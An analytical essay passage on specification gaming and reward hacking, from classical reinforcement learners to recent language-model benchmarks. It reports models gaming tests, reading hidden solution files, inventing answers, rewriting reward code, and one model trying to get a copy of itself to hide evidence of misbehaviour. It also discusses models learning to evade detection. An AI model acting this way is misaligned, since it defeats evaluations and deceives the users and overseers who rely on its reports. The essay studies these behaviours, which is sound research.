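So the sceptic is right that selected gaming reveals little about goals, but it is less clear how far the point extends. Turner later added a note that his essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, though he thought its main lessons carried over to others. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on the same forum, reports that the writer gwern disagreed, holding that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The type of algorithm matters because some programs plan. Murphy's program, for example, picks its moves by their scores, so it does optimize the score, and the pause in Tetris is direct evidence of that.

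Turner also mentions two possible weaknesses in his case. An agent trained on many different tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, might come to care about reward because it is the one thing all the tasks share. He also had not analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a language model. Such a model has already learned from text about reward, so it may already have thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning could strengthen. Turner has since said that he missed this in 2022 and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did then. He still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously, and he regards the gaming seen in 2025 models as a different phenomenon, in which the AI finds unintended solutions but does not pursue reward for its own sake.

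### What receives the specification

That last distinction limits how far Turner's argument supports the sceptic. The definition of gaming concerns only behaviour, and *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) likewise describes reward hacking by its unintended outcomes, not by motive. The boat met this definition without being a reward optimizer, and a more capable system could do the same.

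Anyone can produce gaming by writing a careless enough specification, and will learn mainly that the specification was careless. A sceptic might therefore object that a definition without intent is too easy to satisfy. This is a fair warning about individual anecdotes, but it repeats premise 3 and gives no reason to think that tasks would be easier to specify for a system with intentions.

A second reply is that nobody gave the CoastRunners agent an instruction it could understand or misunderstand. OpenAI gave the score to a training program, which used it to alter the agent. In a 2025 post, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, similarly describes reinforcement learning as a process that strengthens or weakens patterns of computation inside an AI according to the behaviour they cause. If training today works that way, it takes no more account of the designer's purpose than it did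 in 2016. The person or program that assigns the reward may understand the purpose very well, but the update uses only the resulting number. When that number is wrong, as it was for the claw, training strengthens the wrong behaviour.

This reply is correct about the update, but the agent's understanding can still affect whether an exploit spreads. Training can only select from behaviour the agent produces, which enters the formula above through p. An agent that understood the designer's purpose and gave it weight might use the exploit once in 10,000 attempts instead of once in 100. With the other numbers unchanged, the exploit would then need about 10,000 updates to reach half of all attempts, compared with 110. If training stopped after 1,000 updates, the exploit would hardly have spread. Understanding can also make an exploit more likely. A learner that acts at random may never perform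 an intricate exploit, so its p is effectively zero, while a learner that understands how the scoring works could perform it on purpose, and training could then strengthen it.

The third reply is that an exploit can do damage whether or not anyone intended it. Lehman and colleagues describe GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolving it. In one set of experiments, a candidate program scored well if its output was close to a target output stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates got perfect scores at once, although they were still plainly broken. One candidate had deleted the target files, which made the test give full marks to it and all the others. People would call this sabotage if a human programmer did it, but the evolutionary search had no such motive. The deletion still made every later score worthless.

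The reply has a limit, because intent affects how much damage to expect next. A saboteur who failed to delete the files might look for another way to spoil the test, whereas GenProg's search would find one only if mutation happened to produce it.

### Which claims about risk need intent

Ringer distinguishes two ways that training on human approval could lead to deception, which many warnings about advanced AI conflate. In the first, people approve of something they would have rejected if they had known more, and selection during training is enough to make it more common. In the second, training produces an agent with an internal goal that closely tracks approval, and the agent deceives people because doing so serves that goal. Ringer writes that he used to assume a model would play along with its training in order to score well, but he came to think this could happen only after training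 had somehow made the model goal-directed.

Several common claims about risk require only the first route. Flawed rewards can make harmful behaviour frequent, human judges can reward work that only looks good, and a system can end up passing a fixed test while failing at what the test was meant to measure. The stock-market example from Ngo and colleagues also requires only this route. The classical learners' ignorance does not weaken the evidence for these claims, because the mechanism does not depend on what they knew.

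Other claims about gaming require more of the agent. An agent that exploits a loophole the first time it meets one, without having practised anything similar, has to predict that the loophole will increase its reward, so it must be choosing to game. Deliberate concealment requires some representation of what the overseers would object to and what they can see. To plan against correction, an agent must predict what its overseers would change and act before they do, as in Byrnes's account of how the debugging loop breaks. Selection can produce behaviour that resembles concealment when the same test is repeated, as it did in Avida, but it does not anticipate a new test. Evidence for these claims has to come from systems that can represent their overseers. The obvious candidates are recent language models, some of which game a task even though they can say that the user would not want it.

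## Whether understanding the task stops the gaming

The optimistic version of the objection treats gaming as a symptom of ignorance. It runs:

1. Systems such as the CoastRunners boat gamed because they did not know what their designers meant.
2. Capable systems, above all language models, do know what people mean.
3. So capable systems will not game.

The argument still needs the premise that a system which knows a task's purpose will act on it. The student in Krakovna and colleagues' homework comparison knows what homework is for but copies another student's answers anyway.

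A simple formula shows where the missing premise fits. Suppose an exploit would add g points to an agent's score. The agent predicts that the user would mind by an amount d, and gives the user's displeasure a weight w. It uses the exploit when

g > w × d.

Better understanding makes the agent's estimate of d more accurate but doesn't by itself change w. If g is 10 and d is 5, an agent with a w of 1 uses the exploit and an agent with a w of 3 does not, even though both understand the user equally well. The formula is only an illustration, and I don't mean that language models calculate anything like it.

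The sceptic has some reason to expect a high weight in language models, because their developers train them to predict human text and then to follow instructions. Byrnes left language models out of his argument about reward-driven planners for a related reason.

### Language models in the old gridworlds

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, put language models into the AI Safety Gridworlds, nine tiny environments that Leike and colleagues built in 2017 to test reinforcement learners. Five of them have two scores. The agent sees the proxy reward but not the intended score, which measures what the designers wanted.

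Çağatan and Zhao tested four models in 100 episodes from 5 random seeds, with at most 50 moves per episode. Each model received the grid as text, the symbol marking its position, its four possible moves and a record of its last few steps. Çağatan and Zhao withheld the purpose of each task because they wanted the models to explore rather than imitate safe behaviour that might have been in their training data.

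Boat Race is like a small version of CoastRunners. The agent earns visible reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction, and can collect it by going round the circuit or by stepping on and off a single tile. In Absent Supervisor, the short route to the goal crosses a tile that lowers the visible score only when a supervisor is present. In Tomato Watering, the agent is supposed to water plants but can use a bucket that makes every plant look watered.

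| Model (intended / visible score) | Boat Race | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −14.00 / −18.98 | 0.41 / 14.81 | 3.64 / 10.72 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.66 / 9.43 | 13.39 / 28.09 | 3.41 / 13.26 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −9.06 / −19.94 | 5.39 / 22.49 | 5.01 / 5.01 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 48.42 / 24.07 | 12.30 / 25.80 | 3.78 / 7.78 |

In Boat Race, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which reasons at length before each move, completed laps, while GPT-5-mini fell into a loop between two cells. In the episode that Çağatan and Zhao illustrate, the loop began after step 36, and the model wrote in its reasoning that it had been going back and forth, but carried on. They call this reward hacking.

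GPT-5-mini's behaviour looks more like incompetence than gaming, because it did worse than the lap-completing model on both the visible score and the intended one. The prompts printed in the paper also don't include a reward, so the model had no running score to maximize. Even a perfect loop would have scored no higher than completing laps. When Çağatan and Zhao later trained smaller models until they looped consistently, the visible score settled at about 22, slightly below the 24.07 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned by racing.

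Telling a model the goal did help. When Qwen3-235B-Instruct was instructed to complete laps, its intended score rose from −9.06 to 21.96 and its visible score from −19.94 to 6.82. The paper describes its earlier behaviour as a clear exploit, but a model exploiting the visible score would hardly get −19.94. The improvement gives the sceptic some support. Even with the instruction, though, the model scored less than half as much as Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which worked out what to do from the grid without being told.

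The visible and intended scores differ more clearly in the other two environments. In Absent Supervisor, all four models earned far more visible than intended reward. But they took the short route whether or not the supervisor was there, so they were not waiting for the supervisor to leave. If the short route is worth 42 points, the penalty is 30, and the supervisor is present half the time, an agent that always takes the short route averages 27 on the visible score and 12 on the intended one, which is close to what GPT-5-mini got.

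In Tomato Watering, GPT-5-mini's visible score was nearly four times its intended score, which is consistent with using the bucket. Qwen3-235B-Instruct's visible and intended scores were identical, so there is no sign that it benefited from the bucket. But nobody had told the models that the bucket tile was forbidden or that it only changed appearances.

Some of the good behaviour also came from misunderstanding the task. In a test of whether an agent resists being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking had a high intended score of 41.27. Its reasoning showed that it mistook the interruption tile for an item to collect. It walked onto the tile and, after the shutdown, concluded that the item "must have been picked up".

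These results fit premise 1 fairly well, because models that did not know the purpose behaved much like the classical learners. They count somewhat against premise 2, since models that could recognise a racetrack did not infer what the penalty tile was for. They provide little evidence about the missing premise, which concerns models that do know the purpose.

### Training a language model on the visible score

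Çağatan and Zhao also trained four smaller Qwen2.5 models, ranging from 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, the adjustable weights of a network. They rewarded only the visible score. Their method, group relative policy optimization, makes several attempts from the same starting point, four in this case, and compares them:

advantage = (reward of one attempt − group average) / group standard deviation.

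Moves from attempts with a positive advantage become more likely.

Before training, all four models did badly on both scores. After training on Boat Race, models of every size learned to step back and forth on one arrow. For the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, the visible score rose to about 22 while the intended score ended near zero, compared with about 50 for steady laps. Training selected for this gaming, as it did with the boat but not with GPT-5-mini's loop, and developers had already trained these models on human text.

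In Absent Supervisor, two of three runs at 7 billion parameters reached about 10 on the intended score and 25 on the visible one. The runs at 14 billion reached about 25 and 40, although they stopped before training had settled. The larger model scored higher on both measures, but the gap between the two scores stayed at about 15 points on these rounded figures.

Several standard remedies failed. Giving credit for individual steps instead of whole attempts did not change the outcome in Absent Supervisor, and neither did a longer record of past moves. Prompting the model to explore delayed the exploit but did not prevent it. A small bonus for randomness had almost no effect, and one ten times larger made the output incoherent.

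Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failure to the models' "initial competence". The models could read the grid well enough to head for the nearest reward, so they never tried the safe route. But "competence" overstates the ability of models that started near the bottom of the scale. In Boat Race, the visible reward is also nearly the same for laps as for looping, so training might not have favoured laps even if the models had found them.

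None of the remedies involved telling a model what its task was for. The runs show that a language model can acquire an exploit by selection, as simpler learners did, but they don't show whether a model that knew the purpose would still have acquired it. A fairer test of the optimistic conclusion would be to tell the model the purpose and then train it on the same flawed score.

### Gaming by models that recognise the shortcut

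In June 2025, Von Arx, Chan and Barnes published a post for METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, describing cases in which some recent models raised their scores on software and AI research tasks by interfering with the software that evaluated them. When METR asked OpenAI's o3, the main model in the post, whether the user intended this, its answer was no.

The answer o3 gave when asked shows that it had the relevant knowledge, though not what it represented while it was working. It is hard to say that the agent steering the boat had such knowledge. So the simplest form of the optimistic argument fails for o3, because it holds that a system games only if it cannot tell what people want.

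In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) looked at what models wrote during the task itself. They gave seven language model agents a table of data and asked them to predict a target number or label as accurately as possible. Each dataset contained a shortcut that worked on a public test but failed on a hidden one.

In one task, each row came from an entity, such as a user or a device, and its target was

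y = β·x + b + noise.

The term β·x depends on the row's measured features, so a model can learn it legitimately. The offset b is a random number fixed for each entity. Because the same entities appeared in the training data and the public test, an agent could look up an entity's past targets and recover b. The hidden test contained only new entities, so this lookup no longer helped.

Two language models judged runs across the tasks and, on average, classified 57.1 percent as gaming. Another judge then examined runs that both had classified as gaming. For six of the seven agents, it judged that the agent was aware of the shortcut in at least 88 percent of those runs.

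A model can be aware that it is taking a shortcut without knowing that the user objects to it. DeepSeek V4 Pro described the shortcut as a successful strategy in 77.9 percent of its gaming runs and explicitly questioned its validity in only 1.1 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described it as successful in 43.2 percent of its gaming runs and questioned its validity in 34.7 percent. Only the runs in which a model questioned the shortcut are direct evidence that it doubted its method and submitted the result anyway.

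The overall rate may also include runs in which the agent did not knowingly game the task. The judges were told to count both deliberate exploitation and ordinary optimization that ended up fitting the flawed public test. Agents were told that the goal was simply to get the lowest error, and half the runs included no warning about validity. A data scientist could reasonably use an entity's history if the same entities were going to appear in future. I therefore put more weight on the roughly one-third of Claude Sonnet 4.6's gaming runs in which it questioned the method than on the overall rate.

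METR (2026) later found that a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, gamed tasks so often that METR could not reliably measure its ability. METR estimates a model's 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's test suite contains more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

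METR defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about tests or answers that the task was supposed to keep hidden. Counting cheating attempts as failures, as METR normally does, gave an estimate of 11.3 hours (95 percent confidence interval 5 to 40). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) but left no data for several informative long tasks.

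METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. The cheating rate was higher than for any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software, but METR cautions that prompts and task wording can affect the rate. A confidentiality agreement gave OpenAI the right to review the post, and METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

The three estimates also make premise 2 harder to apply, because a model that cheats more will get a higher capability score on a benchmark that counts cheating as success. Anyone who claims that gaming declines with capability needs a measure of capability that excludes gaming. Even under METR's strictest scoring, GPT-5.6 Sol could do about half of the tasks that take a person 11 hours, so a general lack of ability does not explain its cheating.

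### How far instructions reduce gaming

The sceptic's best evidence comes from *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026), which added a folder containing the solution and the tests to each of 89 coding and computer tasks. Software recorded every access to those files, so no judge had to guess at the agent's motives. Five agents attempted every task with no extra instruction and with each of four added instructions. The least specific instruction warned that the task might contain a vulnerability that the agent should avoid. The others mentioned a possible information leak, banned files containing solutions or tests, or named the folder and banned reading it.

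| Agent (percent of runs that gamed) | No instruction | General warning | Leak mentioned | Solution and test files banned | Folder banned by name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

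For four of the five agents, a one-sentence general instruction cut gaming roughly in half, and a specific ban nearly or completely ended it. The CoastRunners boat could not have received such an instruction. In the formula's terms, the four agents seem to give the user's wishes considerable weight once they know them.

Much of the gaming without an instruction may have been honest confusion. Roth and colleagues say that a note in the folder indicated that agents should not explore it, but the note they print describes what the files are for and does not forbid reading them. On one task, Claude Opus 5 read the reference solution, said so in its final report and offered to redo the work without it. The software recorded this as gaming, though it is very different from concealed cheating.

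Gemini 3.1 Pro is the clearest exception, since it gamed more often with the general warning than without it. On one task with that warning, it considered whether using the supplied solution might be an unintended exploit, then concluded that it was legitimate problem-solving. Knowing more about the user's wishes did not help in this case because the model interpreted them as allowing the shortcut. Under the ban on the named folder, GLM-5.2 similarly reasoned that a ban on reading the files might not cover running them.

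Even the successful bans are of limited practical use, because designers can prohibit a shortcut by name only if they already know about it, and then they can often remove it instead. Roth and colleagues therefore regard the general warning as the most realistic condition. Under that warning, four of the agents still gamed in 12 to 25 percent of runs. The true rates could be higher, because the researchers' software detects only the shortcuts they planted.

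Prasad and colleagues found a much weaker effect. In half their runs, they added a rule that warned against leakage, duplicated data, overlapping entities and other shortcuts. The average gaming rate fell only from 60.2 to 54.0 percent. GPT-5.4 improved the most, from 62.2 to 37.8 percent, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose from 51.1 to 59.4 percent. Asking agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it made little difference. Among runs with at least one logged experiment, 56.3 percent gamed with this step and 55.6 percent without it.

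Differences between the two benchmarks could explain the gap. A folder of solutions is easy to recognise and leave alone, whereas the overlap between two datasets is also a useful statistical pattern, and agents were told to keep improving the score until time ran out. Most of the models also differ, and Roth and colleagues tested newer versions of several. Newer models may follow such rules better, but comparing different tasks cannot establish that.

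Removing rules against cheating may make an agent cheat more. In a small preliminary trial, Prasad and colleagues used a benchmark in which an agent trains a smaller language model. They detected no cheating in four runs with the original rules. After they deleted four rules that prohibited particular kinds of cheating, the agent cheated in four of five runs. The runs had different time limits and used two small models, so the result is only suggestive.

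A third set of tests supports the sceptic in a different way. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) reports tests of models in eight settings, five of which did not involve coding. In one setting, the model had to complete several written tasks, but the file describing one of them was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring program, saw that it checked only the format of the answer, and invented a summary of an article that did not exist.

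Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues then told models to skip any task they could not solve. Gaming fell to 7 percent for Grok 4 and below 3 percent for every other model. Many models seem to have invented answers because they had no acceptable way to leave one out. The same idea worked less well on coding problems with one deliberately wrong test, where the only way to pass every test was to accommodate the error.

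Banning the specific exploit in each of the eight settings lowered the average gaming rate for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. The ban brought gaming close to zero in a simulated sales job where a model could reach its quota only by recording invalid sales, but it had less effect on the faulty coding problems. The researchers expect such bans to work less well in ordinary use, because developers will not know every exploit in advance.

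How often capable models game varies too much between benchmarks for a single percentage from these studies to describe it. Roth and colleagues also ran four of their models on two other benchmarks. The same four models gamed in 78 to 100 percent of cases on one, where tests contradicted the written task, and in at most 2 percent on the other.

### Whether training reduces it

If understanding alone does not stop gaming, developers might train models to give more weight to what users want. The training that produces today's reasoning models does not seem to do this by default. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. Gaming rose in every pair, by 32 to 170 percent of its earlier rate. The average rise was 43 percent in the non-coding settings and 301 percent in the coding ones.

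One explanation is that training rewarded gaming, since developers train these models on many coding problems and some of the rewarded solutions may have been exploits. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite Anthropic's explanation that Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote code tailored to particular tests partly because training had rewarded this. Another explanation is that the models became more skilled. Before the extra training, some could not make enough progress in the harder settings to game them, so part of the rise may come from new ability rather than a change in what the models favour.

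After training, the models also wrote more often about features relevant to gaming, such as the fact that an answer could score well without the task description. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not tell whether the models had begun to notice these features or only to write them down. If the models had begun to notice them, a better understanding of the scoring gave them more opportunities to game.

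More reasoning on a given task did not reliably reduce gaming either. Every model gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low effort, although for three of the six the difference was within the margin of error. But the two Claude models gamed as much or more when they did no reasoning at all, and every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced gaming.

There is less evidence on whether training directly against gaming works. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment in which Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that became progressively easier to game. In under 1 percent of later attempts, the models rewrote the program that calculated their reward, which nobody had trained them to do. Neither retraining on examples without gaming nor training the models to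 be harmless eliminated the behavior.

The same review describes the evidence on gaming as a consistent but weak positive signal, based on that experiment and one from 2025. According to the review, models can behave this way, but it is doubtful that they would under natural conditions. The sceptic can fairly raise the same doubt about the planted shortcuts. It applies less to METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol, because METR was trying to measure ability and the cheating interfered with the measurement.

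A future fall in measured gaming would support the optimistic conclusion only if models had not just become better at hiding it. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's visible misbehaviour partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch something worse. In some incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR says it could become more worried if later models misbehave much less, since training may have taught them to evade detection. It thinks outside testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to settle this before a model's release.

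## What makes an optimizer weak: search power and general capability

Premise 2 of the objection is that the classical learners are weak optimizers. An optimizer can be weak because it finds poor solutions to the task it is working on, or because it can handle only that task and needs enormous practice to learn it. In people, skill at a task and general ability to learn tend to go together. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) points out that nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn it. A machine may have reached the same level without such an ability, and we can then infer little from its skill at chess about what else it could learn.

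### Search power in bits

Search power is how far into the best-scoring part of a set of options a process reaches on one task. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, proposed a measure of it. Count the options that score at least as well as the one the process found, divide by the number of all options, and take the negative logarithm to base 2:

search power = −log₂ (options scoring at least as well / all options).

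A process that finds the second best of eight options gets −log₂(2/8), or 2 bits. One that finds a one-in-a-million option gets about 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576.

Random sampling alone can reach 20 bits with enough draws. Suppose someone draws n options at random and keeps the best. The chance that none of them falls in the top fraction f is (1 − f)ⁿ, which equals one half when f is about 0.69/n. For a million draws, f is about 0.69 in a million, or about 20.5 bits. Doubling the number of draws adds only one bit, so ten more bits require about a thousand times as many draws.

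A process that builds on partial success gets much further than one that searches blindly. For example, 40 on-off switches have about 1.1 trillion possible settings, so finding the single correct one counts as 40 bits of search power. If the score is the number of switches set correctly, a searcher who flips each switch once, and keeps only the flips that raise the score, finds the correct setting in 40 flips. A blind searcher would need hundreds of billions of draws for an even chance of finding it. Evolution and reinforcement learning also build on partial success, though real scores are rarely this orderly.

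Applying the measure to a gaming agent requires choosing a score to rank the options by. The CoastRunners boat found a rare and excellent policy when ranked by points, but did worse than many clumsy policies when ranked by progress round the course. Premise 2 has to concern points, because training optimized them, so the boat's failure at the race is not a sign of weak search.

The number of bits also depends on what would have happened by default. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review of optimization measures, replaces the count of options with the default probability of doing at least as well. One commenter notes that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the same result corresponds to a different number of bits in each place. For a game-playing agent, the default could be random button presses, random network weights or an average person's play. There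 is no agreed default, so any exact figure for a classical case would be somewhat arbitrary.

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, a follow-up from the same autumn, Yudkowsky argues that programs so often look stupid because people give no credit for solutions that are obvious to them. A program that misses an obvious solution seems worse than mindless, no matter how rare its own solution is among all the possible ones. People can easily react this way to the burning boat.

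The measure also leaves out the resources an optimizer uses. A commenter on the first post objected that, ignoring time and the number of attempts, the best algorithm is usually to try everything. Yudkowsky distinguishes intelligence from bits of search power. He would divide search power by the resources used, and he defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". By that standard he considers natural selection stupid, even though it produced butterflies, which human engineers cannot yet build.

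### Two measures of general capability

General capability is competence across many different tasks, including new ones. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define it as a weighted sum over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward cannot exceed 1:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect there. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

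A toy version with three environments shows the effect. Their descriptions take 2, 5 and 20 bits, so their weights are 1/4, 1/32 and about one in a million. A specialist that scores 1 in the 20-bit environment and 0 in the others gets a total of about 0.00000095. A mediocre all-rounder that scores 0.4 in the two simple environments and 0 in the complex one gets 0.1125, more than 100,000 times as much. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a very simple learner that keeps a table of which actions have tended to bring reward, because Deep Blue played chess superbly but could do nothing else.

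The weights are open to dispute. Legg and Hutter base them on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by performance across many environments but rejects that justification for the weights. The length of a description also depends on the computer that runs it, and Hibbard (2008) showed that the measure is unbiased only if one restricts the choice of computer. Nobody can calculate the sum exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment.

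Legg and Hutter's measure counts reward exactly as the environment gives it, so an agent that circles does well in an environment that rewards circling. An agent that is very capable by this measure is therefore good at earning reward in many environments, including those that reward the wrong behavior.

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills. Over a given range of tasks, a system is more intelligent if it reaches the same skill with less built-in knowledge and less practice, and tasks that demand more generalization count for more. He argues that with unlimited training data, experimenters can get a system to any level of skill without it generalizing well. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, doubts that intelligence is only this efficiency but accepts that the efficiency is a sign of intelligence. Premise 2 needs only the narrower claim,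 because a high score that took a vast amount of practice is evidence of search power, not of this kind of efficiency.

### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) reports the OpenAI experiment that produced the box riding. Teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers played in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. At each step, the hiders earned 1 if all were out of sight and lost 1 if any was visible, and the seekers received the opposite reward. The seekers could not move for the first 40 percent of each episode, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Agents received no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

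The agents learned by playing against each other, so each team's progress gave the other a new problem to solve.

| New strategy | Episodes played by then (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Hiders build forts from boxes and lock them in place | 25 million |
| Seekers use ramps to climb into the forts | 100 million |
| Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them | 110 million |
| Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the fort | 380 million |
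| Hiders lock every box before building | Later still |

The box riding, which Baker and colleagues call surfing, was possible because agents could push themselves along even when they were off the ground, and a box moved with any agent that stood on it and held it. The researchers had expected ramp locking to be the last stage, and they write that the two later strategies surprised them.

A person playing one episode a minute, day and night, would need about 720 years to play the search's 380 million episodes. Baker and colleagues report that training their standard model took 34 hours for 132.3 million episodes, and at that rate the whole search would take about four days. The volume of play mattered, since experiments that used 16,000 or 8,000 short stretches of play per update, instead of the standard 64,000, never converged.

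Baker and colleagues then tested whether the agents had learned anything more general. They trained the agents on five new tasks that used the same kinds of object and the same controls. For comparison, they also trained networks with random initial weights and agents previously rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both on two tasks that combined navigation with memory and one that involved placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the agents rewarded for novelty on a task that involved counting hidden boxes.

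The fifth task was to build a shelter around a cylinder. The hiders had been building shelters for hundreds of millions of episodes, yet the networks with random weights learned this task slightly faster. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were too entangled with the original game to reuse. When they tested agents from successive stages of training, later agents were better at the navigation tasks but not consistently better at handling objects. The agents had become much better at hide-and-seek while gaining little general capability.

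### The Q*bert bug

*Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) used a simpler method on eight Atari games. Its evolution strategy, of a type that dates from the 1970s, starts with a random neural network of about 1.7 million weights. It repeatedly makes 798 slightly altered copies, plays one game with each, and moves the original weights towards a weighted average of the 50 best copies. A thousand of these updates would take about 800,000 games. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did three runs for each Atari game, each using 400 processors for 10 hours.

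In Q*bert, the player scores by hopping between platforms and avoiding enemies. The method found two strange ways to play. In one, the agent collected some points and then stopped trying to complete the level. It waited for an enemy to come close and jumped off the edge, and the enemy followed and died. The agent lost a life, but the kill earned enough points to replace it, so the agent could keep doing this.

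The other was a bug. After finishing the first level, the agent hopped around seemingly at random. The platforms then began to blink, and the score climbed to nearly a million within the time limit without the game moving on to the next level. Chrabaszcz and colleagues call the scores unprecedented and say they do not know why the game behaves this way.

The exploit was fragile. Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested the finished network in 30 games, each starting with a short, variable period of inactivity, and 22 of them ended with a low score. The best run's average of 263,242 is consistent with eight games scoring near a million and the rest far below. The other two runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137.

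The same method did badly on games that people find easy to understand. In Seaquest, where the player commands a submarine, the agent dived to the bottom and fired left and right until its oxygen ran out. In the racing game Enduro, it accelerated down the middle of the road and bounced off the cars in front. Both strategies score far better than random play, and Chrabaszcz and colleagues think they are local optima, meaning that the search could not escape them through small changes to the weights.

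This makes "thorough" a slightly misleading word for these searches. They went a long way wherever each small change improved the result, but they missed good options that lay beyond worse ones. In Seaquest, for example, a thorough player would have tried coming up for air, and the search did not.

### In which sense the learners were weak

Premise 2 is true of these systems if it refers to breadth, transfer or sample efficiency (how much a system learns from each trial). The hide-and-seek agents learned little that they could use in other tasks, and the evolved Q*bert player could not reliably handle a delayed start. Both needed far more practice than a person would.

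The claim that the optimizers in early specification gaming examples were weak is false if it means that they searched poorly for reward. Box surfing surprised the game's designers, and the Q*bert bug surprised the researchers who found it. This is fairly modest evidence that the optimizers searched further than people had, because people can be surprised by an exploit without having searched long and hard for it.

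Go is a better comparison because people had studied it for thousands of years. Dharna and colleagues quote David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo, on its successor AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against itself for 40 days. It rediscovered the standard corner sequences that human players use, then dropped some of them for its own, which leading players now study. Silver describes the process as millions of small discoveries, each building on earlier ones. AlphaGo Zero was a strong optimizer at Go, even though it could only play Go.

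So a narrow optimizer is not necessarily weak at search, and the classical exploits cannot all be explained by learners too weak to find anything better. Some were exploits that people had missed. A sceptic who accepts this can still ask how much search it took to find them.

### The argument from cheap trials

The revised argument concedes the search power and denies that it carries over.

1. The classical learners found their exploits through enormous numbers of trials.
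2. Each trial was nearly free, produced a score at once, and ended with the world restored to its starting state.
3. A system acting in the real world gets few trials, waits for the results, pays for its failures and cannot start again.
4. The search power of the classical learners therefore does not transfer to such a system.

This argument is better than the original premise 2 because it holds even though narrow learners can search deeply. Suppose an AI system runs a company and tries one new strategy a day. It could make 3,650 attempts in ten years, but would need about a million years to make 380 million. Taking the best of 3,650 random draws gives about 12 bits, compared with 29 for the best of 380 million.

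The experiments also support this. Box surfing appeared about 270 million episodes after the hiders began locking the ramps away, and training with too little play per update never converged. Legg and Hutter write that solving a problem in the very long run "might not require much intelligence at all", because trying a vast number of solutions might eventually work. A long search in the real world would also produce many failures. For example, people would probably notice a company's 40 clumsy attempts at fraud before it tried a clever one.

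The bit counts overstate the case, however, because they assume blind search. The 40 switches, for example, needed only 40 flips. A system that learns from each failure can get far on a few thousand trials, and a thousand copies that pooled their experience would have a thousand times as many. Premise 3 also fits actions that can't be restarted, such as running a company through a financial year, much better than actions that can be restarted in seconds, such as running a program.

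### Current training also uses cheap trials

Developers of current models have returned to trials that are quick and easy to repeat. Dharna and colleagues note that developers use reinforcement learning to teach foundation models skills such as mathematics and coding. A coding problem resembles an Atari game in that the model submits a program, the tests produce a score, and the computer discards the attempt and starts again. An exploit that appears in a few attempts can become more common during training, as the boat's circling did.

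Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that gaming increased after such training, which supports this reply, although greater skill may explain part of the increase. The small models that learned an exploit in Çağatan and Zhao's gridworlds also support the reply. Neither result shows how the amount of practice behind a leading model compares with 380 million episodes. Leading models resemble the classical cases in the kind of training they receive, and a model that already knows a lot about code may need much less of it.

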